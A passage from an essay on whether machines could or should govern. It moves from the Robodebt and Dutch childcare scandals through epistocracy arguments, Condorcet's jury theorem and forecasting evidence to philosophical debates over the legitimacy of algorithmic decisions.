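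A repeated error is at least easier to undo once a government admits it. Australia could identify debts that rested on averaging and cancel them together. The Dutch authorities had to work out what different officials had done to each family, which is one reason compensation has taken so long. But while the Australian scheme was running, an appeal corrected one debt and left the formula unchanged. A tribunal can protect people from an official's mistake by overturning the decision, but to protect them from a faulty program, it must be able to stop the program or require the department to change it.

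### Nobody to answer for the decision

The Royal Commission said there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people of them during the online phase of Robodebt (quoted in Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023, *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*). People could still speak to staff by telephone if they found the number. A witness before the Senate inquiry, quoted in *Robodebt* (2022), asked "How do you fight that?" when recalling a phone call in which they were told their circumstances had changed, although they had not.

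Clarke and colleagues cite the barrister Hogan-Doran, who asked in 2017 whether the decision-maker in such a scheme is the programmer, the policy-maker, the official with legal authority or the computer. In Robodebt, each of these people could say another was responsible. A programmer had followed instructions, the policy-makers had relied on officials for legal advice, and the officials with authority over debts had not looked at the cases. A computer cannot resign or give evidence to an inquiry. The Dutch case shows that involving a person in the decision does not solve this problem if that person receives only a score. Officials can answer for a decision only if they know the reasons for it and have the power to change it.

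Holmes's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked the government to consider a common legal framework for automated decisions. Under it, people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain the process in plain language, and independent experts could examine the rules. The commission also proposed a body with the power to audit such systems. The government accepted the recommendations at least in principle. Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* argues that the reforms since then protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes of the harm.

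### Crude rules chosen by people

Supporters of machine government can reply that neither scandal is much evidence about capable machines. Nataliya Ilyushina, an economist at RMIT University in Melbourne, compares Robodebt to giving a task to an underqualified employee. In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, she says "it is not the machine that failed" and blames people for misjudging what it could do.

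She is largely right about the averaging. Robodebt did not learn from data or weigh evidence, and people chose its one bad assumption against legal advice. It does not contradict Meehl either, because the officers it replaced could get better information from employers. The department could have run a test like his by comparing the averages with what its officers had found in the roughly 20,000 reviewed files it had for each year. A program with accurate pay records for every fortnight would not have needed to average. The Dutch all-or-nothing rule also supports her, because it shows that people can ruin families with a bad rule and very little computing.

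But ministers and officials would still choose a more capable machine's task, decide how much to test it, and receive the complaints. In Australia they wanted to save A$1.7 billion over five years from a package in which Robodebt was the main item, though Murray and colleagues put the scheme's eventual net cost at A$565 million. The hoped-for savings gave ministers and officials a reason not to look closely, and better software would not have removed that motive. The reply therefore moves the fault from the machine to the people in charge of it, and anyone who proposes to give machines more power has to say who will correct those people.

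A more capable system's mistakes may also be harder to find. Murray and colleagues point out that Robodebt's harms were predictable because its method was so simple. A tribunal member could see the error by comparing an average with a few payslips. The Dutch model was more sophisticated, and neither the parents it flagged nor the officials who opened their files could see that nationality had counted against the parents. A more accurate model would wrongly accuse fewer people, but they might find it harder to show that it was wrong.

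## The argument that machines would govern more competently, 2003 to 2026

The argument for giving a capable machine political power takes its structure from an older argument for giving more power to people who know more. Plato wanted philosophers to rule, and Mill wanted the educated to have extra votes. David Estlund's *Why Not Epistocracy* (2003) is the most useful modern statement of this argument for epistocracy, although Estlund opposes it. He makes the case as strongly as he can because he thinks the usual replies to it are weak.

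### The case for rule by those who know

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some political questions have better and worse answers, whatever anyone thinks about them.
2. Some people know these answers better than others do.
3. Those who know better should have authority over those who know less.
4. So those who know best should rule.

The first premise is a modest claim. Estlund (2009) explains in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that anyone who thinks sex discrimination is unjust already accepts one political truth. The second premise is also hard to deny, since almost everybody believes some people's political judgment is much worse than their own. Estlund therefore accepts both premises and argues against the third.

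An argument for machines needs only a new second premise, that a computer system knows the answers better than people do. Danaher makes this change, relying on the point in Lippert-Rasmussen's *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) that those who know best need not be a permanent class of superior people. They may know best about one kind of decision, for a limited time. This makes the argument more plausible for machines than it was for philosophers. A program could have authority over where to build schools because it predicts pupil numbers well, and have none over foreign policy.

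Aristotle objected to Plato that the wisest citizen would govern better with others than alone. Estlund illustrates this with a school test, on which the best pupil in a class would score higher in a team with the next best few than alone. But Aristotle made an exception for someone so much wiser than everyone else that other people's advice could only do harm, and he thought such a person ought to rule. People who want a far more intelligent machine to govern are in effect claiming that it will fall under this exception.

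### A right to competent decisions

Estlund's best-known opponent is the philosopher Jason Brennan. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), he imagines three juries. One pays no attention to the trial, one decides on the basis of a conspiracy theory, and one convicts a man because he is a Muslim. He argues that no court should enforce their verdicts, even if they happen to be correct. From this he draws a "competence principle" that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property, or seriously damage their prospects, through a decision made incompetently or in a morally unreasonable way.

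Brennan thinks the principle covers voters too, because they choose governments that can do all these things by force. Since a single vote hardly ever matters, he does not expect voters to inform themselves. He suggests an exam, like a driving test, to exclude people who are badly misinformed about the election. He claims only that this would be less unjust than letting everybody vote and would probably lead to better policies.

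The comparison with juries has a practical weakness. A judge can question twelve jurors about one case, but a state would have to examine millions of voters. The party in power would also have a strong incentive to influence the questions. Southern US states used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting until Congress banned the tests in 1965.

Even if Brennan is right about voters, his principle only establishes who should not rule, as he is careful to note. A supporter of machines must still show that a particular machine is competent. Robodebt would have failed that test, since officials never checked whether averaging gave the right income.

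The principle also applies to each decision separately. Brennan says that a defendant whose jury decided irrationally has a decisive complaint, even if the same jury decided every other case well. Formulas usually beat specialists on average accuracy, but a program that makes fewer mistakes than any official might still refuse one woman's benefit because of an obviously false entry in her file. By Brennan's standard the state may not enforce that refusal, so a competent machine government would need some way to catch each such case.

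### Bartlett's list of human limits

*The Case for Government by Artificial Intelligence* (Bartlett, 2016) argues directly for letting machines govern. Steven James Bartlett, a philosopher who has also written on psychology, takes it as established that people have governed themselves dismally, and he lists the reasons. Their intelligence and memory are limited, and each generation must relearn the same things. They organise information badly, cannot grasp very complex problems as a whole, and make errors of fact and judgment. Their psychological limits are just as serious, since they pursue the interests of their own group, let emotion overrule reason, overrate their own species, and become obsessed with politics.

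Bartlett uses "political obsession" to mean the pleasure of belonging to a side. A party gives people an identity and a ready-made set of beliefs, and an election gives them a contest to enjoy. He thinks the same dispositions help cause persecution and war. He hopes a government of machines would end campaigns, insults and broken promises.

Bartlett's argument about complexity starts from a finding in psychology that most people can hold only five to nine unrelated items in mind at once. He asks how people with that limit could understand a world of nearly 200 countries. But no single person has to, because institutions share the work. A finance ministry, for example, divides the work on a budget among hundreds of officials, who write things down and use computers. Bartlett compares a machine with one unaided human mind, but the fair comparison is with an institution that already uses machines.

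He also compares government with self-driving cars. He says pride will make people resist giving up the wheel, but they will accept it because fewer of them will die. When a human driver crashes into someone speeding the wrong way down a motorway, hardly any other driver learns from it. A network of self-driving cars could pass the lesson to every car at once.

This is Bartlett's best argument, because governments do repeat one another's mistakes. But a network that can correct every car overnight can spread a fault to every car just as quickly, much as Robodebt repeated its one error. Like Plato's story of the pilot, the comparison also leaves out who chooses the destination. And people often disagree about whether a policy has failed, whereas everybody agrees that a car crash is a failure.

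Bartlett avoids this disagreement by declining to define "good government", because he says the debate about it would never end. He asks only that government be intelligent, reasonable, efficient and effective. Apart from "reasonable", these words mostly describe how well a government pursues its aims. A government could be intelligent, efficient and effective at expelling a minority. If "reasonable" is supposed to rule that out, it includes the moral judgments he meant to set aside, and somebody has to make them before a machine can govern.

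He ends less confidently than he begins. He says that government by machine will have faults nobody can foresee, and that people should introduce it gradually. He also allows that people might instead recognise their own limits and learn to correct them without depending so heavily on machines, but he does not say which is more likely. People honest enough about their failings to hand over power wisely, though, may also be honest enough to improve the government they have.

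### The presidents' IQ scores

Part of Bartlett's evidence is false. To show how little intelligence voters require of a president, he lists IQ estimates for twelve American presidents, from 91 for George W. Bush to 182 for Bill Clinton. He attributes the estimates to the Lovenstein Institute of Scranton, Pennsylvania, which he describes as a think tank of psychiatrists, historians and other scholars that has published such findings since 1973.

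The institute never existed. According to the Museum of Hoaxes' *The Lovenstein Institute IQ Report*, the scores began as a joke on a website and spread by e-mail in July 2001. *The Guardian* reported them as news on 19 July, the day after the fact-checking site Snopes had exposed the hoax, and later published a retraction. *George W. Bush Low Intelligence Myth Debunked* (2001), from the Unit for the Study of Personality in Politics, an American university research group, also warned of the hoax that August. The History News Network found no telephone listing for the institute and no books by either scholar named in its report. Bartlett used the table fifteen years later, with a caution that the figures were approximate.

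Without the table, his essay has no evidence that any president was of below-average intelligence, or that Democratic presidents were cleverer than Republican ones. He also loses a smaller argument, that a think tank would not have studied presidents' intelligence for three decades unless people valued it. His main argument still stands, because it doesn't depend on how clever the presidents were. He says that even an IQ above 150 would mean little against the complexity of world affairs.

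The mistake counts against his care with evidence, and it is a small example of the failing he describes when he quotes the journalist H. L. Mencken's remark that people think an idea is true because it pleases them. A machine would not automatically do better. A language model trained on published text will have learned from the false table too, and it needs some way to distinguish the hoax from its debunking.

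### From a lottery to a machine

Another argument for machine government starts from a proposal to replace elections with a lottery. In 2014 the philosopher Alexander Guerrero suggested that each area of policy, such as farming or tax, should have its own legislature of about 300 people chosen by lot, who would serve for three years and hear from experts before making law. Rich interests now find it worthwhile to win over a powerful politician, but they would gain much less from one of 300 members with a short term and a single subject. Guerrero argued that such legislatures might follow the public's wishes more closely than elected ones and make better laws.

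Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, imagines an AI called Landru, named after a computer that rules a planet in *Star Trek*. It follows public opinion through surveys and social media, gives every person's views equal weight, and drafts better laws than politicians do. Politicians begin to copy its drafts. When one of them ignores its advice and things go badly, the angry public votes to let Landru decide everything. Landru would be quicker than a legislature chosen by lot, would not need three years to learn about farming, and would cost less. So anyone who favors choosing legislators by lot only because it is responsive and produces good results should prefer Landru.

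Slater does not want this conclusion, and he uses it to argue that the two merits are not all that matters, though Guerrero never said they were. He says both systems lack authorization by the public. He compares citizens to an employer whose assistant orders furniture without asking. She can reasonably object even if she would have chosen the same furniture. If she had told the assistant to decide such things, he would not have wronged her, but she still would not have made the choice herself. Slater thinks a people governs itself only if it regularly authorizes important decisions and understands them well enough to be responsible for the results. He would allow Landru to draft laws if it could explain them and the public then voted.

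The comparison is weaker for a country than for an office. The employer gets the furniture she chose, but a citizen who voted against a law did not choose it, and one who voted for it made almost no difference. Slater has to say that the people as a whole chose the law. He also counts voting for representatives as authorization, even though representatives pass many laws most voters have never heard of. If an election every four years is enough to authorize a parliament, a supporter of Landru will ask why a vote on Landru every four years would not be enough. Slater rejects a single vote for all time but leaves open how often the public must vote and on how much, and much of the difference between his position and the one he attacks depends on this.

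### Raz on useful authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers a more precise test of when to obey someone who knows better. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that one party normally has authority over another if the second will act better on the reasons they already have by following the first's instructions than by deciding alone. For example, a driver who wants to avoid killing anyone does better to obey the speed limit on an unfamiliar road than to estimate a safe speed at every bend, so the limit has authority over her.

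On this view, authority varies by person and by question. A pharmacist may have authority over a patient about the dose of a drug but not about how much the state should spend on drugs. A rule that binds a beginner may have less authority over an expert. A machine could therefore acquire authority on one question after another by being the better guide, without anyone appointing it.

Raz makes an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Marriage is an obvious case. Even if a program arranged happier marriages than people choose for themselves, most adults would still think the choice was theirs, and a state that enforced the program's matches would have no authority over them.

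It is less clear which public decisions are like marriage. Hardly anyone needs to decide for themselves how thick the asphalt on a road should be. Going to war, writing a constitution or choosing an official language seem different, because they settle what kind of country people live in and what they may have to die for. But Raz's exception is about a person running her own life, and voters also decide for everyone else. Brennan makes this point against democrats generally, arguing that people have a right to govern themselves but not to govern others. Anyone who applies the exception to a whole people must explain why a citizen should accept a worse decision so that her neighbours can share in making it.

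Daniel Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise*, identifies a further obstacle to rule by experts. Obeying an expert helps people only if they can reliably find out what the expert requires more easily than they can judge the matter themselves. He argues that in a society where people disagree deeply, citizens often have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts, or have reason to obey different ones, so no expert gains authority over everybody. Machines face the same obstacle. If three companies' systems recommend three different budgets, a voter who could tell which system was right might not need any of them. The obstacle is smallest where a system has a public record of how its predictions turned out, because voters can read that record even if they couldn't make the predictions themselves.

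### Condorcet's jury theorem

Supporters of machines usually compare a machine with an individual voter or politician. Yet in a democracy it is a majority that decides, and a majority can be much more accurate than its members. The Marquis de Condorcet proved this in 1785. Suppose *n* voters, an odd number, face a question with two possible answers, and each independently has a chance *p* of choosing the right one. The chance that the majority is right is

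P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. With three voters who are each right 55% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.55³, or about 0.17. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or about 0.41. Together that makes about 57%, slightly better than one voter alone. The advantage grows with numbers, but so does the disadvantage if voters are slightly worse than a coin.

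| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 55% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

A machine that was right 90% of the time would be more accurate than any one of these voters or a committee of 101 of them, but less accurate than an electorate of 1,001.

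The theorem also implies that a majority can become less accurate when voters rely on the same adviser. If all 1,001 copy one that is right 90% of the time, each voter becomes far more accurate, but the majority's accuracy falls from 99.9% to 90% because they all make the same mistakes. The result is similar if only 200 voters follow the adviser and the other 801 judge for themselves. On average, the 801 will favour the right answer by about 80 votes, too few to outvote the 200 when the adviser is wrong, so the majority is again right only about 90% of the time. A popular chatbot could have this effect on an election without being given any formal power. Copies of one language model also tend to make the same mistakes, so asking a thousand of them is not equivalent to asking a thousand people.

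The theorem offers democrats limited comfort, because even Estlund, who might be expected to welcome it, gives three reasons why it does not fit real elections. First, many political choices have more than two options, and whoever reduces them to two may already have removed the best. Second, the theorem works only if voters are better than chance by a fair margin. Third, people can easily be worse than chance, because their mistakes follow a pattern. In a racist society, for example, most voters may be wrong about every question that involves race.

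His example understates the second problem. He says that 1,000 people who are each right 51% of the time are almost certain to produce a correct majority. The formula puts the probability at only about 73%, and it would take more than 13,000 such voters to reach 99%. Real voters also read the same newspapers and listen to the same politicians, so they are far from independent even without a machine. The theorem cannot establish that an electorate is wiser than a good machine, but it does show that a machine wiser than each voter is not necessarily wiser than the electorate.

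### Forecasting and policy analysis

Experiments can partly answer how accurate machines are about politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting political experts' forecasts and found no field in which they clearly beat crude rules that extended past trends. He later identified "superforecasters", amateurs and professionals with exceptionally good records, who do much better. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares people and language models on the same questions about future events, reported that the best models had overtaken members of the public but still trailed the superforecasters. It estimated that the models would catch up around the end of 2026 if the trend continued. Arguments against machine government that depend on people remaining better forecasters are therefore unlikely to hold up.

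Most of these questions are about whether something will happen by a certain date, such as whether a central bank will raise interest rates by June. A government more often needs to know what would happen if it raised a tax, for example, and what would happen if it did not. Only one of those two forecasts can be checked, because the government will either raise the tax or not. A good record of predicting events is therefore only indirect evidence of an ability to predict the effects of policies.

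Current language models can also do much of a policy analyst's work. They can read a long bill, collect the research on it, write a program to estimate its cost, and set out the arguments on each side. People can check much of this by rerunning the program or looking up the research. A recommendation to pass the bill can't be checked this way because it depends, like the choice between the road-builders, on how much weight each effect gets.

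### Knowing better and being the boss

Estlund thinks that even a perfect record would not settle who should rule. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Doctors know more than their patients, but their right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. And if being right were enough to justify ruling, Catholics could rightly govern everyone else as long as Catholicism were true. Most people, including many Catholics, reject that conclusion.

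Estlund says rule by the more competent lacks a justification that all reasonable points of view could accept. He excludes crazy or vicious views, so a racist's objection carries no weight, but a view can be mistaken and still be reasonable. Mill's proposal to give graduates extra votes fails this test. Education may improve people's judgment, but graduates may also share some bias that does more harm than their education does good. The state could correct for race, class and sex by choosing a representative sample of graduates, but someone could still reasonably suspect a bias that no one has thought to measure.

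This suspicion applies easily to a trained model. The Dutch tax authority's officials did not know that their model counted foreign nationality against parents, and a citizen may reasonably wonder what else such a system contains. But researchers can test a model on thousands of invented cases that differ in a single detail, which they can hardly do with a country's graduates. Estlund also objects to comparisons that place some citizens above others, and this part of his objection would not apply to a machine that knew better than everyone, because all citizens would be equal in relation to it. However, the people who trained the machine and can change it would still stand above the rest.

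Brennan replies that he claims only that incompetent people should not be bosses, not that experts should be. He knows this does not fully escape the problem, because someone still has to draw the line between competent and incompetent voters, and reasonable people will disagree about where. He accepts Estlund's test and concludes that epistocracy and democracy each break a principle of justice, but that democracy breaks the more important one.

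A more serious reply is that democracy also fails Estlund's test. Thomas Mulligan argues that Estlund's objections to epistocracy would rule out every plausible form of government. Caplan similarly argued that a majority bosses people just as much as a panel of economists would. Estlund agrees in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), and says that his question sometimes has a good answer.

Estlund compares the authority of democracy to that of a jury. A verdict binds even when it is wrong, so a jailer has no right to release a prisoner just because he believes him innocent. Verdicts have this force because the jury's procedure tends to reach the truth, and all reasonable people can see that it does. They would not have it if juries tossed a coin. Democracy likewise has to be better than chance, but it only has to be the most accurate of the procedures that every reasonable point of view can accept,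 not the most accurate of all. Estlund adds that people who never agreed to such a system are bound as if they had, because they would have been wrong to refuse.

Estlund's argument is a strong reason not to install a machine today, since reasonable people have plenty of grounds to doubt one, but it is a weaker reason to rule one out permanently. Suppose a system had advised on hospital funding for thirty years, independent bodies had tested it throughout, and people had repeatedly died because its advice was ignored. Fewer and fewer objections to it would be reasonable, and by Estlund's own reasoning it might eventually be wrong to refuse it authority. Lippert-Rasmussen also concludes that Estlund's argument does not block every form of epistocracy, though he argues separately that greater expertise does not always justify greater authority.

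Landa and Pevnick (2019) reject the choice between democracy and epistocracy, arguing that a well-functioning representative democracy already produces a kind of rule by the knowledgeable while avoiding the objections about disagreement and hidden bias. If they are right, a very good machine might influence government as a very good adviser does, by persuading representatives whom voters can dismiss.

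### Aims that nobody has set in advance

The Spanish political philosopher Daniel Innerarity objects that a machine can look for the best way to reach a goal, but political goals are not given in advance. Much of politics consists of people finding out what they want as a community, and changing their minds when they hear from one another. On this view, there is often no right answer for a machine to find before people have debated the question.

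Supporters can reply that a machine could ask people what they want, as Landru does. But even a complete record of everyone's opinions may not contain a collective aim. Estlund discusses a problem that the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have studied, and it applies readily to a decision about a road. Suppose a council of three will build a new road only if the town needs it and can afford it.

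| | Does the town need it? | Can the town afford it? | Build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | No | No |
| Second member | No | Yes | No |
| Third member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The machine will build the road if it follows the majority on each reason, but not if it follows the majority on the conclusion. Even if it knows exactly what all three people think, someone still has to tell it which majority counts. Estlund thinks a democracy can accept this, because a vote can produce a decision without expressing one consistent opinion. The problem is harder for Landru, because its only justification for ruling is that it carries out what the people want.

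Innerarity's objection does not apply to every decision. Nearly everyone wants clean water and fewer deaths from cancer, so a system that found cheaper ways to achieve them would not have to wait for a debate about what makes a good life. But people agree on many aims only until they learn the cost. A town may want quiet streets, then decide they are not worth the price of a bypass. This makes it hard for citizens to choose the aims and leave the means to machines, because people often cannot settle the aims until they have seen the means. A machine could show the town what each choice would cost, but residents would still have to look at the figures and argue about them.

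## Whether rule by algorithm can be legitimate, 2016 to 2026

A town may argue over every figure, leave the rest to a machine and be pleased with the result, but the machine's decisions may still not rightfully bind the residents. Danaher raised this problem in 2016, and much of the later debate responds to him. He grants that algorithms often decide better than officials, but objects that people cannot take part in a decision, or judge it, when they cannot follow how a system reached it. He distinguishes this from the more familiar worry about privacy. A government could get everyone's consent to use their data and still rule them by a formula that nobody understands.

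### Participation and understanding

Danaher's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A legitimate procedure for making public decisions must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. The more a government relies on algorithms, the less people can do either.
3. So growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

The first premise depends on how much people have to understand. Taxpayers might know that a program picks out likely tax evaders without knowing which facts count against them. Danaher thinks this is too little, because a state that respects its citizens as equals must let them examine and dispute those facts. He does not expect them to follow every detail. It remains unclear how much understanding between these two levels is enough, so whether a system passes might depend on how strict the test is.

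He gives three reasons for the second premise. Companies and governments keep many programs secret, to protect a business or to stop people from gaming the system. Trained models develop their own rules, and their makers often cannot explain why a model produced a certain result. New programs usually run on top of older ones by other teams, so even someone who understands one program may not understand what they do together. A parliament could deal with the secrecy by changing the law, but not with the other two problems.

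Danaher uses an Amazon warehouse as an illustration. An older warehouse keeps books together and furniture together, so workers who know the scheme can find things. Amazon's program puts each item wherever there is space, so a kettle may end up beside a novel. This is apparently much more efficient, but a worker can find the kettle only by following the program's route. Danaher fears the same will happen in government, where officials will adopt a simple system because it works, replace it with more complicated ones, and eventually be unable to manage without them.

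The warehouse supports the second premise better than the first. It shows how people come to depend on a system they cannot follow, but hardly anyone would call the shelving illegitimate. Workers can leave the job, the shelving deprives nobody of money or liberty, and no one disputes what a warehouse is for. Taxes and prison sentences differ in all three respects. These differences, more than the complexity of the system, are why the state owes people an explanation.

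### Why Danaher would not ban the systems

Some critics, such as the writer Evgeny Morozov, want people to resist these systems and even sabotage them. Danaher doubts that this would work, because people rely every day on the devices that supply the data and hardly notice them. He also thinks resistance would sacrifice too many benefits. An understaffed tax office that stopped using algorithms would miss connections between financial records, and public services would lose tax revenue. Electricity grids that monitor supply and demand can also make better use of renewable power.

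Danaher also considers Tal Zarsky's argument that automatic systems could be fairer. Officials who decide whom to search for weapons may single out minorities without realising it, and an automatic system could avoid this. Zarsky suggests that members of a privileged majority may prefer human officials because they expect those officials to favour them. Danaher does not go that far, since programmers can build the same prejudices into software.

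These concessions weaken his conclusion. On his mixed account of legitimacy, good results and fair treatment both count, so opacity is one drawback among several, and an opaque system may be able to make up for it.

### Four remedies

Danaher next asks whether people could keep the algorithms and still understand and take part in decisions. He examines four proposals and doubts that any would be enough alone.

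The most familiar safeguard is human review. Since 1995, European law has given people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that a computer makes alone. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, and the law professor Jason Schultz proposed that people should also learn when an algorithm has singled them out, see the evidence and the reasoning, and be able to appeal to an impartial judge. Danaher objects that reviewers cannot check a system that no human can follow. If only experts can follow it, citizens and judges have to take the experts' word, and the result is epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. Governments already depend on experts, but he sees no reason to be content with that.

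He gives up on review too easily. Few judges understand DNA analysis or bridge engineering, but they can hear two experts who disagree and make each answer the other. Reviewers can also find that a decision is wrong without understanding the whole system, as the tribunal members did when they compared Robodebt's averages with people's payslips.

The second remedy is to improve human minds. In 2013 Danaher suggested that drugs or brain implants might help ordinary people reason and remember well enough to prevent an intellectual elite from taking over. He has since pointed out that raising everyone to the level of the cleverest people would not help them follow a system that works with billions of pieces of data. Such improvement might help if the law also limited governments to systems that the cleverest people can understand. But the treatments would have to exist and be available to everyone,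 and people would still need to learn how the systems work.

Another proposal is for citizens to watch the authorities as closely as the authorities watch them, which advocates call "sousveillance", or watching from below. Steve Mann, who founded the movement, argues that people with wearable cameras could confront an office with a recording of how it treated them, rather than relying on their word alone. This could help against a dishonest official, but a recording of a computer refusing a claim shows only that it refused.

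The last remedy is partnership, in which people have their own software to explain the government's software. This was mostly an idea in 2016, but anyone can now paste a refusal letter into a chatbot and ask what it means. One of Danaher's objections, that individuals lack the datasets companies and governments have, matters less now that companies sell access to models trained on such data. Another still holds, because people depend on whoever makes the chatbot.

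Danaher also fears that people would simply obey their assistants. He cites chess, where teams of a person and a computer were then playing better than either alone. Strong players were not always the best partners, because they second-guessed the computer too often. Chess programs have since become so good that a human partner adds little. Some philosophers would reply that a tool can become part of its user's mind, as an email archive can become part of someone's memory. Danaher answers that people who use a calculator get the result without understanding the steps. He finds the idea of merging human brains with computers fanciful, and doubts that people linked in this way would still be separate individuals with a say to protect.

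He concludes that a combination of review and enhancement is the most promising, though he is not optimistic about it.

### The programmers behind the machine

Danaher considers the objection that the people who design the algorithms may be the real rulers. He agrees that this seems right for the warehouse, where managers wanted efficiency and designers built a system to provide it. But he answers that a system may become too complex even for its designers to understand, and that if they do understand it, a small group of experts is governing everyone else, which he also considers illegitimate.

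Both answers are reasonable, but they overlook that a parliament can question a programmer under oath and that voters can remove the government that hired her. Designers can also control a system they do not fully understand, because they choose its data, its goal and the date of the next version. Officials can hold them responsible for those choices even if nobody can explain a particular result.

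### Sætra's magical box

In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, Sætra (2020) asks readers to imagine a society that finds a box of unknown origin. People give the box goals and limits, and it returns policies. Careful tests show that it does much better than human experts, but nobody can discover how it works. Sætra thinks AI may one day resemble this box in some areas of policy, and he says his argument has no force until it does.

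He argues that a society should first settle its fundamental values and then adopt the policies that serve them best. If AI is better than people at finding such policies, he says, it should have the power to find them and put them into effect. He tests this proposal against five objections.

| Objection | Answer | Condition that remains |
|---|---|---|
| People need politics in order to live well | Few people take much part now, and they could still debate society's values | People choose the basic values |
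| People will not accept a government as legitimate if they take no part in it | Politics would be easier to join if it dealt only with values | The choice of values is democratic |
| Machines cannot be moral, so they should not decide about people's lives | This would also rule out self-driving cars and brake assistance | Human beings remain responsible |
| Nobody can follow a machine's reasoning | Politicians often cannot follow their experts either, and people can judge results | People monitor the system and can step in |
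| Nobody answers for a machine's decisions | The makers or a human council could answer for them | The law says who is accountable |

Sætra thinks none of the five objections defeats the proposal if these conditions hold and there is a backup in case the system fails. He is least sure about the first objection, which demands full participation, because debating values may not be enough to meet it. He also sets aside bias, privacy and the loss of freedom, which is partly why he calls his defence "shallow".

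He answers two of the objections too quickly. He states the second as a prediction about what people will accept, but people can accept a government that has no right to rule them. In answering the fourth, he says a decision is transparent by definition if nobody hides anything, even if nobody can understand it, but a defendant given a million numbers instead of a reason would not consider the decision transparent.

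Sætra distinguishes the box from real AI, which companies build, usually for profit. If no human had made the box, he says, no particular group would have grounds to object to its rule. But the box could not collect taxes or lock anyone up by itself, so people would have to enforce its decisions, and others could still ask what gave them the right to do so.

### Judges who cannot explain themselves

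Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, argues that an algorithm's opacity matters less if human officials are opaque too, but he first strengthens the case against algorithms. He imagines a city that must consult its residents before it changes a law, and that holds the meeting somewhere reachable only by helicopter. Everyone is free to attend, but only the rich can afford to. Learning enough about computing to understand an algorithm is also expensive, and the people the system judges are often poor. Most other voters have little reason to learn, since they never expect to deal with the system and one vote changes almost nothing. A government therefore cannot call its decisions comprehensible just because people could understand them after years of study.

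Chomanski then compares algorithms with real judges. He imagines a Queen Oona, who tries criminal cases and is swayed by hunger, prejudice and a wish to please the nobles. She hires a sage who advises her on each case without ever giving reasons, and independent auditors find that the queen's verdicts become more accurate. In another version, the queen develops an instinct she cannot explain, and becomes more accurate still. Chomanski expects people to welcome both changes. Finally, the auditors find that the sage alone would be more accurate than the two together, so the queen defers to the sage whenever they disagree. Chomanski asks readers to assume that this makes the queen's verdicts exactly as accurate as her instinct did. He argues that people who accept the verdicts from her instinct should accept these too, because they are equally accurate and equally unexplained.

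Real judges may not be much better than the queen at explaining themselves. Chomanski cites a review of research which found that the reasons judges give for sentences don't reliably show what influenced them. In one study, judges claimed to weigh many factors when they set bail but mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation. He concludes that comparing real machines with ideal judges is unfair. Since most voters don't know how officials reach decisions, he thinks that they may lose little under algorithms and that results should count for more.

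This is a serious difficulty for Danaher, but a judge's reasons do more than report her thoughts. If she writes that a sentence is long because the burglar had a gun, an appeal court can check whether he had one and whether the law allows her to count it. If he didn't have one, the court can overturn the sentence, whatever her real motive was. Most voters don't have to read her reasons, because lawyers, reporters and the burglar's family will, and other people benefit when those readers find a mistake.

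### Freedom from officials and the need for reasons

Officials who can decide as they like have power over people who need something from them. In 2022 the philosophers Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram used this point to defend automation. They draw on theories that define freedom and equality by how people stand towards each other, so that people are free if nobody can interfere with them at will and equal if nobody ranks above them. A woman whose benefit depends on a clerk's judgment has a reason to flatter the clerk, but she has no need to if a program applies the same rule to everybody. Sparks and Jayaram see such automation as a more complete form of the rule of law. They admit that people may also value a good relationship with those in power, which could be a reason to leave officials some discretion.

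Their argument works best for a fixed rule that the public can read. Automation takes discretion away from clerks but not from the people who write the rule, whom the woman will probably never meet. Robodebt gave clerks almost no discretion, and that did not make anyone freer. If a trained model makes the decision, she may not even know what to object to.

Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari, also writing in 2022, think legitimacy requires officials to give reasons. In the theory they start from, an official's decision must serve the purposes of the elected lawmakers and rest on reasons that fit those purposes, and the public must have access to those reasons. A trained model finds statistical patterns, which may not be reasons of this kind. Suppose a model finds that people who apply for housing benefit late at night make more false claims. The pattern may be real, but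 parliament never made the time of day a ground for refusing the benefit.

Beckman and his co-authors do not reject every use of such models. Their judgment depends on whether a model replaces decisions for which officials used to give reasons, and whether the institution using it still gives reasons. A model that only suggests which tax returns to examine first may do little damage, as long as an official must justify any demand for money with evidence from the return. If the same model set the amount owed, the taxpayer would have no stated reasons to challenge.

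### Citizens as authors of the rules

A government could give each person an excellent explanation without asking the public whether it wanted a machine to decide. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* that people govern themselves only if they can, on reflection, accept the laws they obey as at least reasonable. She objects to "blind deference", having to accept other people's decisions without a chance to examine and contest them. She criticises plans that would make citizens defer blindly to majorities, experts or a few people chosen by lot. A 2023 extension of her argument added the "algocratic shortcut", or blind deference to algorithms.

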